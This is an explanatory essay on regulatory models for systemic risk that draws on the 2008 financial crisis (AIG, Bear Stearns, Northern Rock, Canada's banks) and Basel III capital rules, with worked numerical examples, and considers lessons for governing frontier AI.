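# Regulatory models for fast-moving systemic risk: evidence from finance and its limits for frontier AI

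## What systemic risk is, and how regulatory models differ

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one product spreads and disrupts a whole system that others depend on. The term comes from finance, where one bank's failure can bring down others and leave employers unable to pay wages. The European Union's AI Act also uses it, placing extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that it classes as posing systemic risk. In both fields, firms introduce new products faster than governments write rules for them. This has happened several times in finance, and the outcomes are now known, so people who design rules for AI often look there for evidence about which kinds of oversight work.

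A bank run is the simplest example. Suppose a hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank, which keeps $15 in cash and lends out $85 for several years to borrowers who will repay in full. On an ordinary day a few people want their money and the cash covers them. If everyone asks at once, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry and might get only $60 for them. It then has $75 to pay a hundred people, so the last twenty-five in the queue get nothing. A depositor should therefore wait if she expects the others to wait, but try to withdraw first if she expects them to run. Carletti (2022) explains in *What Can This Year's Nobel Prize Winners in Economics Teach Us About Crises* that worry about what other depositors are doing can be enough to start a panic at a financially healthy bank.

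So far only one bank has failed. The trouble can reach others through interconnection, because banks that lent to the failed one take losses themselves. It can also spread through shared exposures. The hurried sale pushes down the price of similar loans, so banks that never dealt with the failed one find that their own assets are worth less, and their depositors start to worry. A third route is dependence on one supplier. If many banks run their payments through a single computing company, an outage there stops all of them at once, even if none has made a bad loan. Philipp Paech, a professor of financial law at the London School of Economics, sees the last two routes combining in AI. *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* notes that a handful of firms supply the chips, cloud capacity and models on which everyone else relies, and that institutions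 using the same models and data tend to act the same way at the same time.

The usual official definition dates from 2009, when the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board described systemic risk as a disruption to financial services that starts with damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the rest of the economy. The definition centres on what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. For example, a worker who goes unpaid because her employer's bank has closed had no say in how much cash that bank kept. The report containing the definition, BIS's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments*, warns that identifying which firms matter to the system takes a good deal of judgement, and that the answer changes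 with time and conditions. A firm that looks harmless in a calm year may be dangerous in a panic, which is a problem for any law that relies on a fixed list of firms.

### Acting early on weak evidence

Legislation commonly takes years, and a new financial product can reach millions of customers sooner. Officials also know less about firms' business than the firms do. According to Paech, before the 2008 crisis a "shadow banking" sector of some $60 trillion did bank-like business almost entirely out of regulators' sight. Much of it lay outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms and activities that an authority may regulate and those it may not. Paech adds that the longer a gap stays open, the more business practices settle in and the harder they become to undo.

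Acting sooner means acting before the evidence is available. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, treats this as close to a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to lag behind technology. Collingridge's own example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people could have changed the design and use of cars in 1908 but could not have foreseen the air pollution. Now that the pollution is obvious, cars are very hard to change.

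Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and favored decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists related remedies from his work, including keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people who can't foresee a harm also can't tell how much flexibility is worth. For example, nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that Collingridge's advice only works for someone who can predict at least a little.

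Regulators can usually predict a little about the harm a new technology might cause. Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that new technologies need not cause harm in new ways. Most of the successes he reviews in pollution and safety involved new machines that caused harm through familiar mechanisms. He finds the dilemma milder where a small number of competent organisations run the dangerous equipment and build precaution into it, as with nuclear power and civil aviation. It is most severe when scientists have only just identified the mechanism of harm, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when nobody can say where the technology begins and ends. Parson puts artificial intelligence in that last group.

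On this reasoning, a run is a familiar mechanism in any product, so a supervisor who sees long-term lending funded by money that customers can withdraw at short notice need not wait for proof before acting. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are a mixed case. There are few of them, as there are few reactor operators, but how their products might cause damage is much less well understood.

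### Five models and two further choices

The OECD working paper *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy* (King, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) arranges regulatory models along a spectrum by how flexible each is and by what public and private bodies do at each stage.

Command-and-control regulation prescribes the means, for example by requiring every bank to hold cash equal to a tenth of its deposits. A performance-based rule prescribes the result, such as being able to meet thirty days of heavy withdrawals, and leaves the method to the bank. A market-based mechanism changes the price of the risky choice, for instance through a deposit-insurance premium that rises with a bank's reliance on funds likely to be withdrawn suddenly. Under co-regulation, the bankers' association might write the code on cash holdings, while a public authority approves it and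 can step in to enforce it. Under self-regulation, the banks write the code and police one another.

The first two examples are prudential rules, requirements that keep a firm able to survive losses or sudden withdrawals. The best known is a minimum level of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Regulatory models range from state-led to market-led oversight. In state-led oversight, public authorities set the rules, check compliance and enforce. In market-led oversight, competition, disclosure, liability, insurance or private bodies provide most of the discipline. Most real systems fall somewhere in between. King and colleagues find that governments increasingly blend the models in the digital economy, where public bodies still set objectives but private ones choose the means and handle much of the delivery under public oversight. They suggest choosing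 a blend based on its effect on innovation, the character of the market and its firms, and the readiness of public institutions.

The last of those criteria deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a mix of public and private regulation still needs officials who can tell whether the private part is working. The *GSR-25 Best Practice Guidelines* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, favour co-regulation in fast-moving fields such as AI, but with clear lines of accountability. OECD's *Regulating for the future* acknowledges that industry-led schemes can react faster and narrow the information gap, but says they have at times left the public poorly protected. Its example is X, formerly Twitter, which withdrew from a voluntary European Union code.

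Under any of these models, regulators must also choose between fixed rules and supervisory judgement. Supervision is the continuing examination of particular firms by officials who can demand information and use their judgement. A bank can satisfy a fixed cash rule by borrowing the evening before each report and repaying the next morning, but an examiner who asks for the daily figures will notice. Good judgement depends on supervisory capacity, meaning sufficient staff, skill, information, legal power and willingness to act. Rules can provide some of the same advantage if they are based on what an activity does. Paech argues for treating activities that create the same risk alike, regardless of their name or technology, so that an authority can close a gap without waiting for a new statute.

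The remaining choice is between microprudential measures, which address the soundness of a single firm, and macroprudential measures, which address risk building up across all firms together. The two can conflict. A worried bank that sells its loans makes itself safer, but if every bank sells in the same week, prices collapse and all of them are weaker. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, hold that authorities should therefore set such tools by looking at the whole system and then apply them firm by firm, which requires a way to divide the total risk among the firms that create it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) classes current practice in AI as microprudential because it concerns individual models and releases.

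### The arguments for each end of the range

Supporters of market-led oversight argue that engineers, lenders, insurers and buyers each know different things about what a product does, how customers really use it and where it recently came close to failing. Much of this knowledge is never recorded in a form officials could read. People with money at stake have a reason to seek it out, and they can withdraw their money or raise their price within days. Markets also try several approaches at once without anyone ordering them to. Croy, writing about computers in classrooms, argues that it is sensible to pursue several approaches when too little is known to justify choosing one.

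An official who imposes one method on every firm can make matters worse by creating a shared exposure. Every firm then holds the asset that the rule favours, or runs a safety check that misses the same problems. If the official was wrong, all the firms make the same mistake at once, and repealing the rule may take as long as passing it did.

That argument is serious, but it assumes that those who judge the risk also bear the loss, and that failures stay small and separate enough for the survivors to learn from them. Neither assumption holds for systemic risk. A bank's owners can lose no more than they invested, while the damage spreads to people who never dealt with the bank. Competition makes the problem worse because a bank that holds extra cash earns less than its rivals, so even a manager who sees the danger may be unable to act on it alone. A rule that binds every firm removes that disadvantage.

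Parson describes the same imbalance in technology generally, where the benefits tend to be immediate and private, and the harms delayed, diffuse and collective. The case for state-led regulation also applies across borders, since governments compete for business too. Paech warns of a race to the bottom in which the profits appear in one country and the harms in another.

The state may still use its power badly. The best-known failure is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. Parson describes another, drawn from research on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic estimate. A boom in lending or AI investment could easily put the same pressure on regulators. The two camps disagree largely about whether the system would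 survive its first serious failure. Experiment and correction have clear advantages if it would, but if it might not, somebody has to act before that failure happens, and private firms have little reason to do so voluntarily.

### Learning from past cases

Theory does not settle how often each kind of oversight fails in practice. The most direct recent attempt to draw on the record is Paech and Cohen (2026), in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, which the OECD published in June. They worked from case studies of the financial crisis and of the digital finance that followed, eighteen in all according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). From these they identified six recurring challenges, drew lessons from finance for each one, and asked how far the lessons hold for digital markets. The challenges are:

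- the information gap between authorities and firms;
- recognising systemic risk;
- keeping rules adaptable;
- path dependence, meaning that the timing of an intervention shapes what is still possible later;
- making regulation effective;
- co-ordinating across borders.

Paech and Cohen find substantial parallels between finance and digital markets, but also several reasons to expect digital markets to be harder to govern: faster change, opaque algorithms, businesses that span sectors, and quicker entrenchment. They conclude that governing digital markets well would take resources on the scale of the financial reforms that followed the crisis. Paech adds that bank supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability, whereas digital regulators are also arguing over privacy, competition and free expression. This political difference seems to matter more for social media than for catastrophic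 AI failures, which every government presumably wants to avoid.

Case studies are good at showing how something happened, including who knew what, when they knew it and which powers they had. A single case can also refute a sweeping claim, such as that firms will always protect themselves from ruin. Case studies are much weaker evidence of how often a method works, because scholars study the crises that happened, and a danger that a rule prevented leaves little to study. Cases also differ in many respects at once. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, and attributes the improvement to procedures prepared in advance. That is plausible, but preparation was not the only difference, since Bear Stearns and Lehman were investment banks with obligations around the world and Silicon Valley Bank was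 a deposit-taking lender.

A clean record also proves less than it appears to. Parson counts nuclear power as a success, but notes that where disasters are rare and enormous, a few decades without one may reflect either good management or luck. He trusts nuclear power's record somewhat more because reactors have had many small failures from which operators could learn. Frontier AI has a much shorter history.

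Five tests help compare cases from different industries, not only by their final outcomes. The first is sight, which is whether the authority could see the risk building, given its data and the firms and activities it oversaw. The second is timely action, which is whether the authority could act before the harm and did, since many regulators have watched a problem grow when they had the power to stop it. The third is adaptation, which is whether the rules kept up as firms changed their products. The fourth is resistance to gaming and capture, which is whether the system prevented firms from meeting the letter of a rule while keeping the risk, or from influencing the regulator to serve their own interests. The fifth is containment, which is whether the arrangements stopped the damage from spreading after a failure.

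A regime can do well on some of these and badly on others, and improving one may worsen another. A simple fixed rule is hard to bend but quickly goes out of date. An examiner with wide discretion can follow a changing business closely, but spends a lot of time with the people who run it and may come to favor their interests.

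## Before 2008: relying on firms' own risk models and market discipline

In the decade before the 2008 crisis, authorities in the United States and Britain let firms judge much of the financial risk they took. This market-led oversight was based on the argument that people with their own money at stake judge risk better than officials can. Regulators let banks use their own models to work out how much capital they needed, relied on private credit ratings, and allowed large firms to trade new kinds of contracts with each other almost unsupervised.

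### How mortgage risk spread out of sight

Securitisation turns loans into bonds that investors can trade. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 home loans of $200,000 each and sells them to a trust, a legal shell set up by an investment bank. The trust raises the $200 million by selling bonds in three layers, called tranches. Investors in the $10 million junior tranche take the first losses, and those in the $30 million middle tranche take the next. Those in the $160 million senior tranche lose nothing until losses pass $40 million, so a pool of doubtful loans can produce bonds that look very safe. The lender gets its money back at once, so it has much less reason to care whether the borrowers repay. Many of the loans securitised before 2008 were subprime, meaning that the borrowers fell short of the usual standards of income or credit history, and lenders counted on rising house prices to let these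 borrowers refinance.

Banks then repeated the process by gathering middle tranches from many pools into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and slicing it again, so that most of the new bonds also earned top ratings. The method works only if the pools suffer heavy losses at different times. If house prices fall across the country and every pool in the example loses 20%, every middle tranche becomes worthless, and so does every bond made from them, including those with the highest rating.

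A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the bond defaults. Lo, an MIT economist, recounts in *Reading About the Financial Crisis*, a review of twenty-one books, that J.P. Morgan wanted such a product so that banks could lend without carrying the risk of default, and issued its first bundled version in December 1997. But the buyer does not have to own the bond. If investors hold swaps worth $50 million on a $10 million bond, a default costs the bond's owners $10 million and the sellers of the swaps another $50 million, which goes to the buyers if the sellers can pay.

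Banks used swaps to build "synthetic" CDOs, which needed no new mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, found that these were quicker to put together than ordinary CDOs and made it easier to bet for and against the housing boom.

No authority could have added up the total exposure, because bank supervisors and insurance regulators each saw only the firms they oversaw. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Financial Bubbles, Crashes, and Reform* points out that unsupervised independent brokers arranged many of the subprime loans, and that banks sold the resulting securities through private or overseas offerings that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not review.

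Congress had widened the gap with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which put most over-the-counter derivatives (contracts negotiated privately instead of traded on an exchange) beyond the reach of the futures and securities regulators. Supporters thought that large, expert firms could look after themselves. Because of the Act, nobody had to report a swap to a public authority that could see who owed what to whom. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, supervisors realised that CDOs and swaps might concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but they reacted weakly. Paech concludes from this period that authorities have to set up reporting duties and disclosure standards in advance, because they can't create visibility during a panic.

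### AIG

Much of the risk had built up at American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers. A London-based unit, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps on more than $500 billion of assets. The most dangerous were swaps on $78 billion of CDOs, many of them backed by subprime mortgages. Some executives had begun to worry by 2005, according to *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), ThinkAdvisor's account of the commission's findings. The unit still completed 37 deals between September 2005 and July 2006, including one on a CDO that was 93% subprime.

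Besides covering defaults on the bonds it insured, AIG had promised to hand over cash as collateral if their market value fell or if the rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. It could therefore run out of money before any of the bonds defaulted. Goldman Sachs asked it for almost $2 billion in July 2007. Each collateral payment weakened AIG and made a downgrade more likely, which would bring further demands.

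Like the swaps, securities lending drained AIG's cash. Its insurance subsidiaries had lent out securities and put the cash they received into mortgage-related investments, so they had to find cash quickly when the borrowers wanted it back. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes an August 2008 assessment that lists losses from this lending alongside the swaps and the downgrade clauses. State insurance regulators oversaw those subsidiaries, so part of the problem had developed in regulated companies.

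On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion in return for a government stake of almost 80%. Public commitments later rose to about $182 billion. By the end of 2012 the government had recovered more than it put in, but officials could not have counted on that when they acted. AIG's managers maintained that the bonds they had insured were sound and only temporarily hard to sell, yet several of the company's mortgage investments lost principal.

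The commission blamed deregulation in part. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011) reports that AIG had been able to choose a weak federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly supervised savings banks, while the law barred state regulators from regulating its swaps. Insurance rules would have made AIG hold adequate reserves and forbidden contracts that required it to post collateral. Peter Wallison, a commissioner who dissented, instead blamed decades of government policy promoting home ownership. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) quotes his view that the commission never found evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause.

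Wallison has a point about where the bad loans came from, since swaps did not cause the lending to people who could not repay. Swaps matter more for how the crisis spread. A fall in house prices in Florida or Nevada threatened European banks because one company had promised to cover their losses and lacked the cash to do it.

### Credit ratings and banks' own models

Few investors could examine thousands of mortgages, so they relied on credit ratings. The bank that created a bond chose the rating agency and paid its fee, and could take the next deal to a competitor if the agency was too strict. The agencies also had little experience of these securities, and their models used data from years when house prices had not fallen nationwide. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Auditors paid by the AI developers they check have the same conflict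 of interest as the rating agencies.

Capital rules also encouraged banks to hold highly rated bonds, so demand for those bonds partly reflected the rules rather than the market's view of their safety. A bank had to hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counted each asset at a percentage of its value based on its supposed safety. Ordinary mortgages had a weight of 50%, so $100 of them required $4 of capital. Under American rules adopted in 2001, top-rated mortgage bonds had a weight of 20%, so $100 of them required only $1.60. A bank could therefore sell its mortgages, buy back top-rated bonds made from similar mortgages, and free more than half of the capital.

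Basel II, the international capital standard that supervisors agreed in 2004, allowed large banks to use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they had to hold. For each type of loan, a bank estimated how likely the borrower was to default and what share of the loan it would then lose. The capital requirement rose in direct proportion to the estimated loss share, so a bank that expected to lose 20% of a defaulted loan had to hold half as much capital as one that expected to lose 40%.

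There was a good argument for letting banks use their own risk models. A fixed risk weight treats a loan to a strong company like a loan to a weak one, which encourages banks to choose the weak one for its higher interest. A model can distinguish between the two, and banks can update it as their business changes. But a lower risk estimate also raises a bank's profits, and supervisors need staff who understand the model to challenge it. Williams, testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, said that regulatory capital measures had not always fully captured certain risks.

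If ratings and models were wrong, other investors should have noticed and bet against them, and a few did. According to Lo, the hedge-fund manager John Paulson bought swaps on the riskiest mortgage bonds and made a record $4 billion in 2007. His early purchases did not push up the price of the swaps, and the sellers tried to convince him he was making a mistake. Michael Lewis, in one of the books Lo reviews, estimates that between ten and twenty people worldwide made this kind of bet. Some people in the market had the right information, but prices did not reflect it in time to restrain anyone. Buyers also had to pay a steady fee for the swaps, which made it expensive to bet too early.

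Basel II can explain only part of the crisis, because European banks were still moving to it in 2007 and 2008 and the big American commercial banks had not yet switched. The five largest American investment banks, however, already used a version of it under a voluntary arrangement with the SEC.

### The SEC's voluntary programme

Until 2004 the SEC regulated these firms' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities and hold customers' accounts, but no American authority supervised the parent companies. The SEC then offered to let the broker-dealers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns use internal models to calculate capital if each firm accepted supervision of its whole group. European law gave the firms another reason to accept, because groups without such a supervisor at home faced restrictions on their business in Europe.

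The fullest account of this supervision is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an internal audit that a senator requested after Bear Stearns collapsed. Each group had to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and enough liquid assets to last a year without unsecured borrowing. About 13 SEC staff monitored the groups, in teams of three, and seven more inspected them.

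According to its own figures, Bear Stearns met both requirements up to the end. In early March 2008 it had $21 billion of liquid assets and needed $5 billion. Then rumours spread, lenders refused to renew their loans even against good collateral, and by 16 March the firm had agreed to a rescue sale to JP Morgan. The SEC's test had assumed that secured lending would continue, but Bear Stearns had been less sure. From November 2006 it tried to arrange committed credit lines, and it ran a 60-day cash forecast that did not assume secured loans would be available. The firm knew more about its danger than its regulator did, as supporters of market-led oversight would expect, but it still relied on high leverage and raised no new capital in 2007.

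SEC staff could have pressed Bear Stearns to hold more capital. Basel II combines minimum capital requirements with public disclosure and review by supervisors, who should demand more than the minimum when a bank's risks call for it. The auditors' outside expert found no sign that the staff had asked Bear Stearns for more capital before March 2008, and thought the staff had acted as if they had no mandate to ask while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10%.

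The Commission's staff knew that the firm's mortgage holdings had exceeded its own internal limits, that its leverage was high and that its risk managers had at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. They discussed these problems but did not make the firm fix them. The Commission had also approved four of the five firms before its inspectors had finished examining them, and the responsible division let the firms' internal auditors do work that the rule reserved for external auditors.

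The division called the audit flawed and inaccurate but accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. The SEC Office of Inspector General had not set out to explain the collapse in its audit, and it did not claim that weak supervision had caused it.

By the time the audit appeared, the programme had almost no firms left to supervise. Lehman had announced its bankruptcy, Bank of America was buying Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, confirmed that the programme was ending and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". The SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) attributes the auditors' main findings to the SEC's lack of legal authority over the parent companies and to the firms' freedom to leave the programme.

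That explains some of the failure, but probably not most of it. A firm that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and faced trouble in Europe, so the SEC had more leverage than Cox implied. The staff also mostly did not press Bear Stearns, rather than pressing it hard and being refused.

### The 2004 rule change and leverage

A popular account gives the programme a much larger role. In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, wrote that the old rule had limited a broker-dealer's debt to about 12 times its net capital, and that the big firms could not have borrowed so heavily under it without much more capital. The *New York Times* then reported that Bear Stearns's leverage had risen to 33 to 1 after the change. Many readers concluded that the SEC had removed a 12-to-1 limit on leverage and that the banks had promptly risen to 33 to 1, and several prominent economists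 repeated this.

Lo shows that this version is wrong. The 12-to-1 figure was a warning level attached to a limit of 15 to 1, which covered only unsecured debt and did not apply to large broker-dealers. They instead had to hold net capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them. The 33-to-1 figure compares the whole group's assets with its shareholders' equity, so the two figures measure different things at different companies. Leverage had also been high years earlier. Lo quotes GAO's *Financial Crisis Highlights Need to Improve Oversight of Leverage at Financial Institutions* (2009), which looked at four of the five groups and found that three had ratios of 28 to 1 or more at the end of 1998, higher than their ratios at the end of 2006.

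Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, argues that the SEC left the minimum capital requirement alone but changed how firms measured their capital. A broker-dealer must subtract a "haircut" from its net worth for each risky asset it holds. After 2004, it could use its own models to set the haircuts, and the SEC expected the total to fall by about 40%. For example, a broker-dealer with a net worth of $10 billion and haircuts of $5 billion has $5 billion of net capital. If its haircuts fall by 40%, it has $7 billion, and its parent company can move the extra $2 billion into other businesses without raising money from shareholders.

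Kwak adds that leverage did rise at every one of the banks after 2004, and that 1998 is a poor standard of safety because the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management frightened markets that year. He says he doesn't know how much the rule contributed and suggests it may not have been much, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence. The SEC did not remove a cap, but it gave the firms room to expand in exchange for supervision that it never properly carried out.

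### Northern Rock

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) did not have the SEC's legal problem, because Northern Rock was an ordinary deposit-taking bank that the FSA had the power to regulate. The bank had openly become the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing in the money markets instead of relying on customers' deposits. Scoop's *Cablegate*, a republished US embassy cable, describes how lending between banks dried up in August 2007 and Northern Rock had to turn to the Bank of England. Depositors then rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

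About eighteen months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel decided to give the bank the lightest level of supervision. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that the panel lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three. The bank was funding its rapid growth with money that lenders could stop supplying within weeks, so the danger could easily build up entirely between two reviews.

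The FSA asked its internal auditors to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision of Northern Rock, and published a summary in March 2008. The auditors named four failings. Supervisors had not followed up with the bank's managers on how changing markets might hurt its business model, and the FSA had not made proper use of the information on risk it already had. 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008) also lists poor review by the supervisors' line managers and too few people working directly on the bank. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, on the trade site Risk.net, reports that supervisors had held key meetings without keeping a record.

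Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that its supervision of Northern Rock had fallen below an acceptable standard. But he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). He had an interest in saying so, but he may have been right. A tougher supervisor could have made Northern Rock borrow for longer periods or hold more cash, but no one can say whether that would have been enough when funding markets closed. The FSA mainly blamed the bank's directors, and its board confirmed its support for a "principles-based" approach, which makes a firm's managers primarily responsible for its safety.

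Northern Rock is harder for supporters of state-led oversight to explain than AIG, because the FSA had the legal power and much of the information but assigned too few people and asked too few questions. American supervisors had a similar record. In March 2009 the GAO told Congress that regulators had found numerous weaknesses in large institutions' risk management before the crisis began.

### Canada

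Canada's banks used risk weights too, but they also faced a limit that did not depend on models or ratings. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, their main prudential supervisor, generally capped a bank's total assets at 20 times its capital. A bank at that limit would lose all its capital if its assets fell 5% in value, compared with about 3% for Bear Stearns at 33 to 1. No large Canadian bank failed in the crisis, and none needed the government to inject capital.

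Canada's banks did receive help. Between 2008 and 2010 the government bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from lenders through Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, a state-owned insurer. The purchases gave lenders cash when other funding was scarce. The Bank of Canada also lent to them. The mortgage purchases added little risk for taxpayers because the government already backed the insurance on those loans. But that backing meant taxpayers had already been carrying much of the mortgage risk, and it accounted for part of the banks' apparent strength.

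The leverage cap doesn't fully explain Canada's better outcome either. American commercial banks also had a leverage limit, but many got into serious trouble, partly because the limit excluded much of what they held in off-balance-sheet vehicles. Canadian lenders made fewer subprime loans and kept more of their mortgages, which gave them a reason to check the borrowers. Canadian law also required insurance on mortgages with small down payments. Canada had no nationwide collapse in house prices comparable to the American one, so its banks faced an easier test.

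Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2011), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, attribute the difference between Canada and the United States to how their banking systems developed over the long term. A few large Canadian banks had absorbed mortgage lending and investment banking, the two businesses where the American crisis began, and a single regulator oversaw them all. The United States had developed a fragmented banking system since the early nineteenth century, so its securities markets, investment banks and money market funds grew up outside the banks, under several competing regulators. NBER's *Why Canada Didn't Have a Banking Crisis in 2008* (2011), a summary of the same research, adds that the size and diversification of Canada's banks made them sturdier.

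According to that account, the Canadian supervisor had a much easier job because a few banks it already examined held most of the important risks. Another government could copy the leverage cap within a few years, but would find the structure of the industry far harder to copy. It might not want to, since a country with so few large banks has less competition and would suffer badly if one failed.

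## After 2008: capital rules, stress tests and buffers for banks

A Canadian bank could not loosen the cap on its total assets by changing its risk model. After the crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that wrote Basel II, added a similar limit to the international standard. Its new agreement, Basel III, kept the risk weights, tightened the definition of capital and set minimum holdings of liquid assets, so a large bank now has to meet several requirements at once.

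### Capital, buffers and the leverage ratio

Before 2008, the rules counted some hybrid debt as top-quality capital, although it could not absorb losses while the bank was still operating. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) lists this among the faults Basel III had to correct. The new standard requires common equity (shareholders' money and retained profits) of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 capital, which adds certain bonds that convert into shares or lose their value when the bank is in trouble, must be at least 6%. Total capital, which also includes some long-term debt that ranks behind depositors, must be at least 8%.

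A hypothetical bank has $1,000 of assets: $400 of government bonds with a risk weight of 0%, $400 of mortgages with a weight of 35%, and $200 of company loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $0 + $140 + $200 = $340. It has $34 of common equity and no other Tier 1 capital. The leverage ratio ignores the weights and divides Tier 1 capital by total assets plus some off-balance-sheet commitments, of which this bank has none. Some of the companies then default, and the bank loses $10.

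| | Before the loss | After the loss | Basel III minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity | $34 | $24 | |
| Total assets | $1,000 | $990 | |
| Risk-weighted assets | $340 | $330 | |
| Equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 10% | 7.3% | 4.5%, plus buffers |
| Leverage ratio | 3.4% | 2.4% | 3% |

The bank still has more than the 4.5% minimum for common equity. But it has no other Tier 1 capital, so its equity must also cover the 6% Tier 1 requirement. That leaves about 1.3 percentage points towards the capital conservation buffer, which should be 2.5%. (This assumes the bank has enough subordinated debt to reach the 8% total.) A bank may run this buffer down, but it then has to keep more of its profits. With just over half the buffer left, this one may distribute at most 40% of its earnings as dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. If it had less than a quarter left, it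 could distribute nothing.

The leverage ratio has no such gradual zone for an ordinary bank. At 2.4%, the bank has broken a minimum requirement, and its supervisor will expect a plan to restore its capital. American law sets out increasingly severe steps. An undercapitalised bank must stop paying dividends and limit its growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have to put it into receivership or a similar process within 90 days. The example bank would reach that point after losing roughly another $4.

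The bank could return to 3% by raising $5.70 from shareholders, or by selling $190 of government bonds to repay debt, which would cut its assets to $800 and leave its company loans unchanged. A leverage ratio alone can therefore push a bank to sell its safest assets. Without a leverage ratio, risk weights encourage banks to buy more of any asset the rules wrongly treat as safe. The Basel Committee found that the two requirements restrain different kinds of bank, and at different stages of the economic cycle, which is a reasonable case for keeping both.

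The most systemically important banks also face a capital surcharge of 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. With a 2% surcharge, the example bank would need another $6.80 of capital.

Bear Stearns met its capital requirement but failed when lenders stopped lending to it. Basel III therefore also requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a severe scenario, and enough stable funding for a year. The 30-day requirement assumes a rate of withdrawal that a real run can exceed. In 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw most of its deposits within two days.

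### Different weights for the same loans

Basel III still let large banks use their own models to estimate risk weights. If the example bank's model gave its mortgages a weight of 15% instead of 35%, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $260 and its capital ratio would rise from 10% to 13%. The bank would own the same loans and have the same $34 to absorb losses.

The Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large international banks assessed the same hypothetical set of loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. These differences could shift a reported capital ratio of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although 22 of the 32 banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark. In a wider comparison, the Committee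 attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in what banks owned.

So the models contained useful information, but an investor comparing two banks could easily mistake an optimistic model for a stronger balance sheet. Under the Committee's final reforms, agreed in December 2017, a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights, which limits the benefit of an optimistic model. American regulators now want to go further. According to RegAlert's summary, *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), their March proposal would remove internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures.

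### Saving capital during a boom

Basel III also has a buffer that authorities can change with the credit cycle. When lending grows unusually fast, they can raise this countercyclical buffer from zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, or higher if they choose. They can release it in a downturn so that banks can take losses without cutting lending. A buffer of 1% would require the example bank to hold $3.40 more during the boom.

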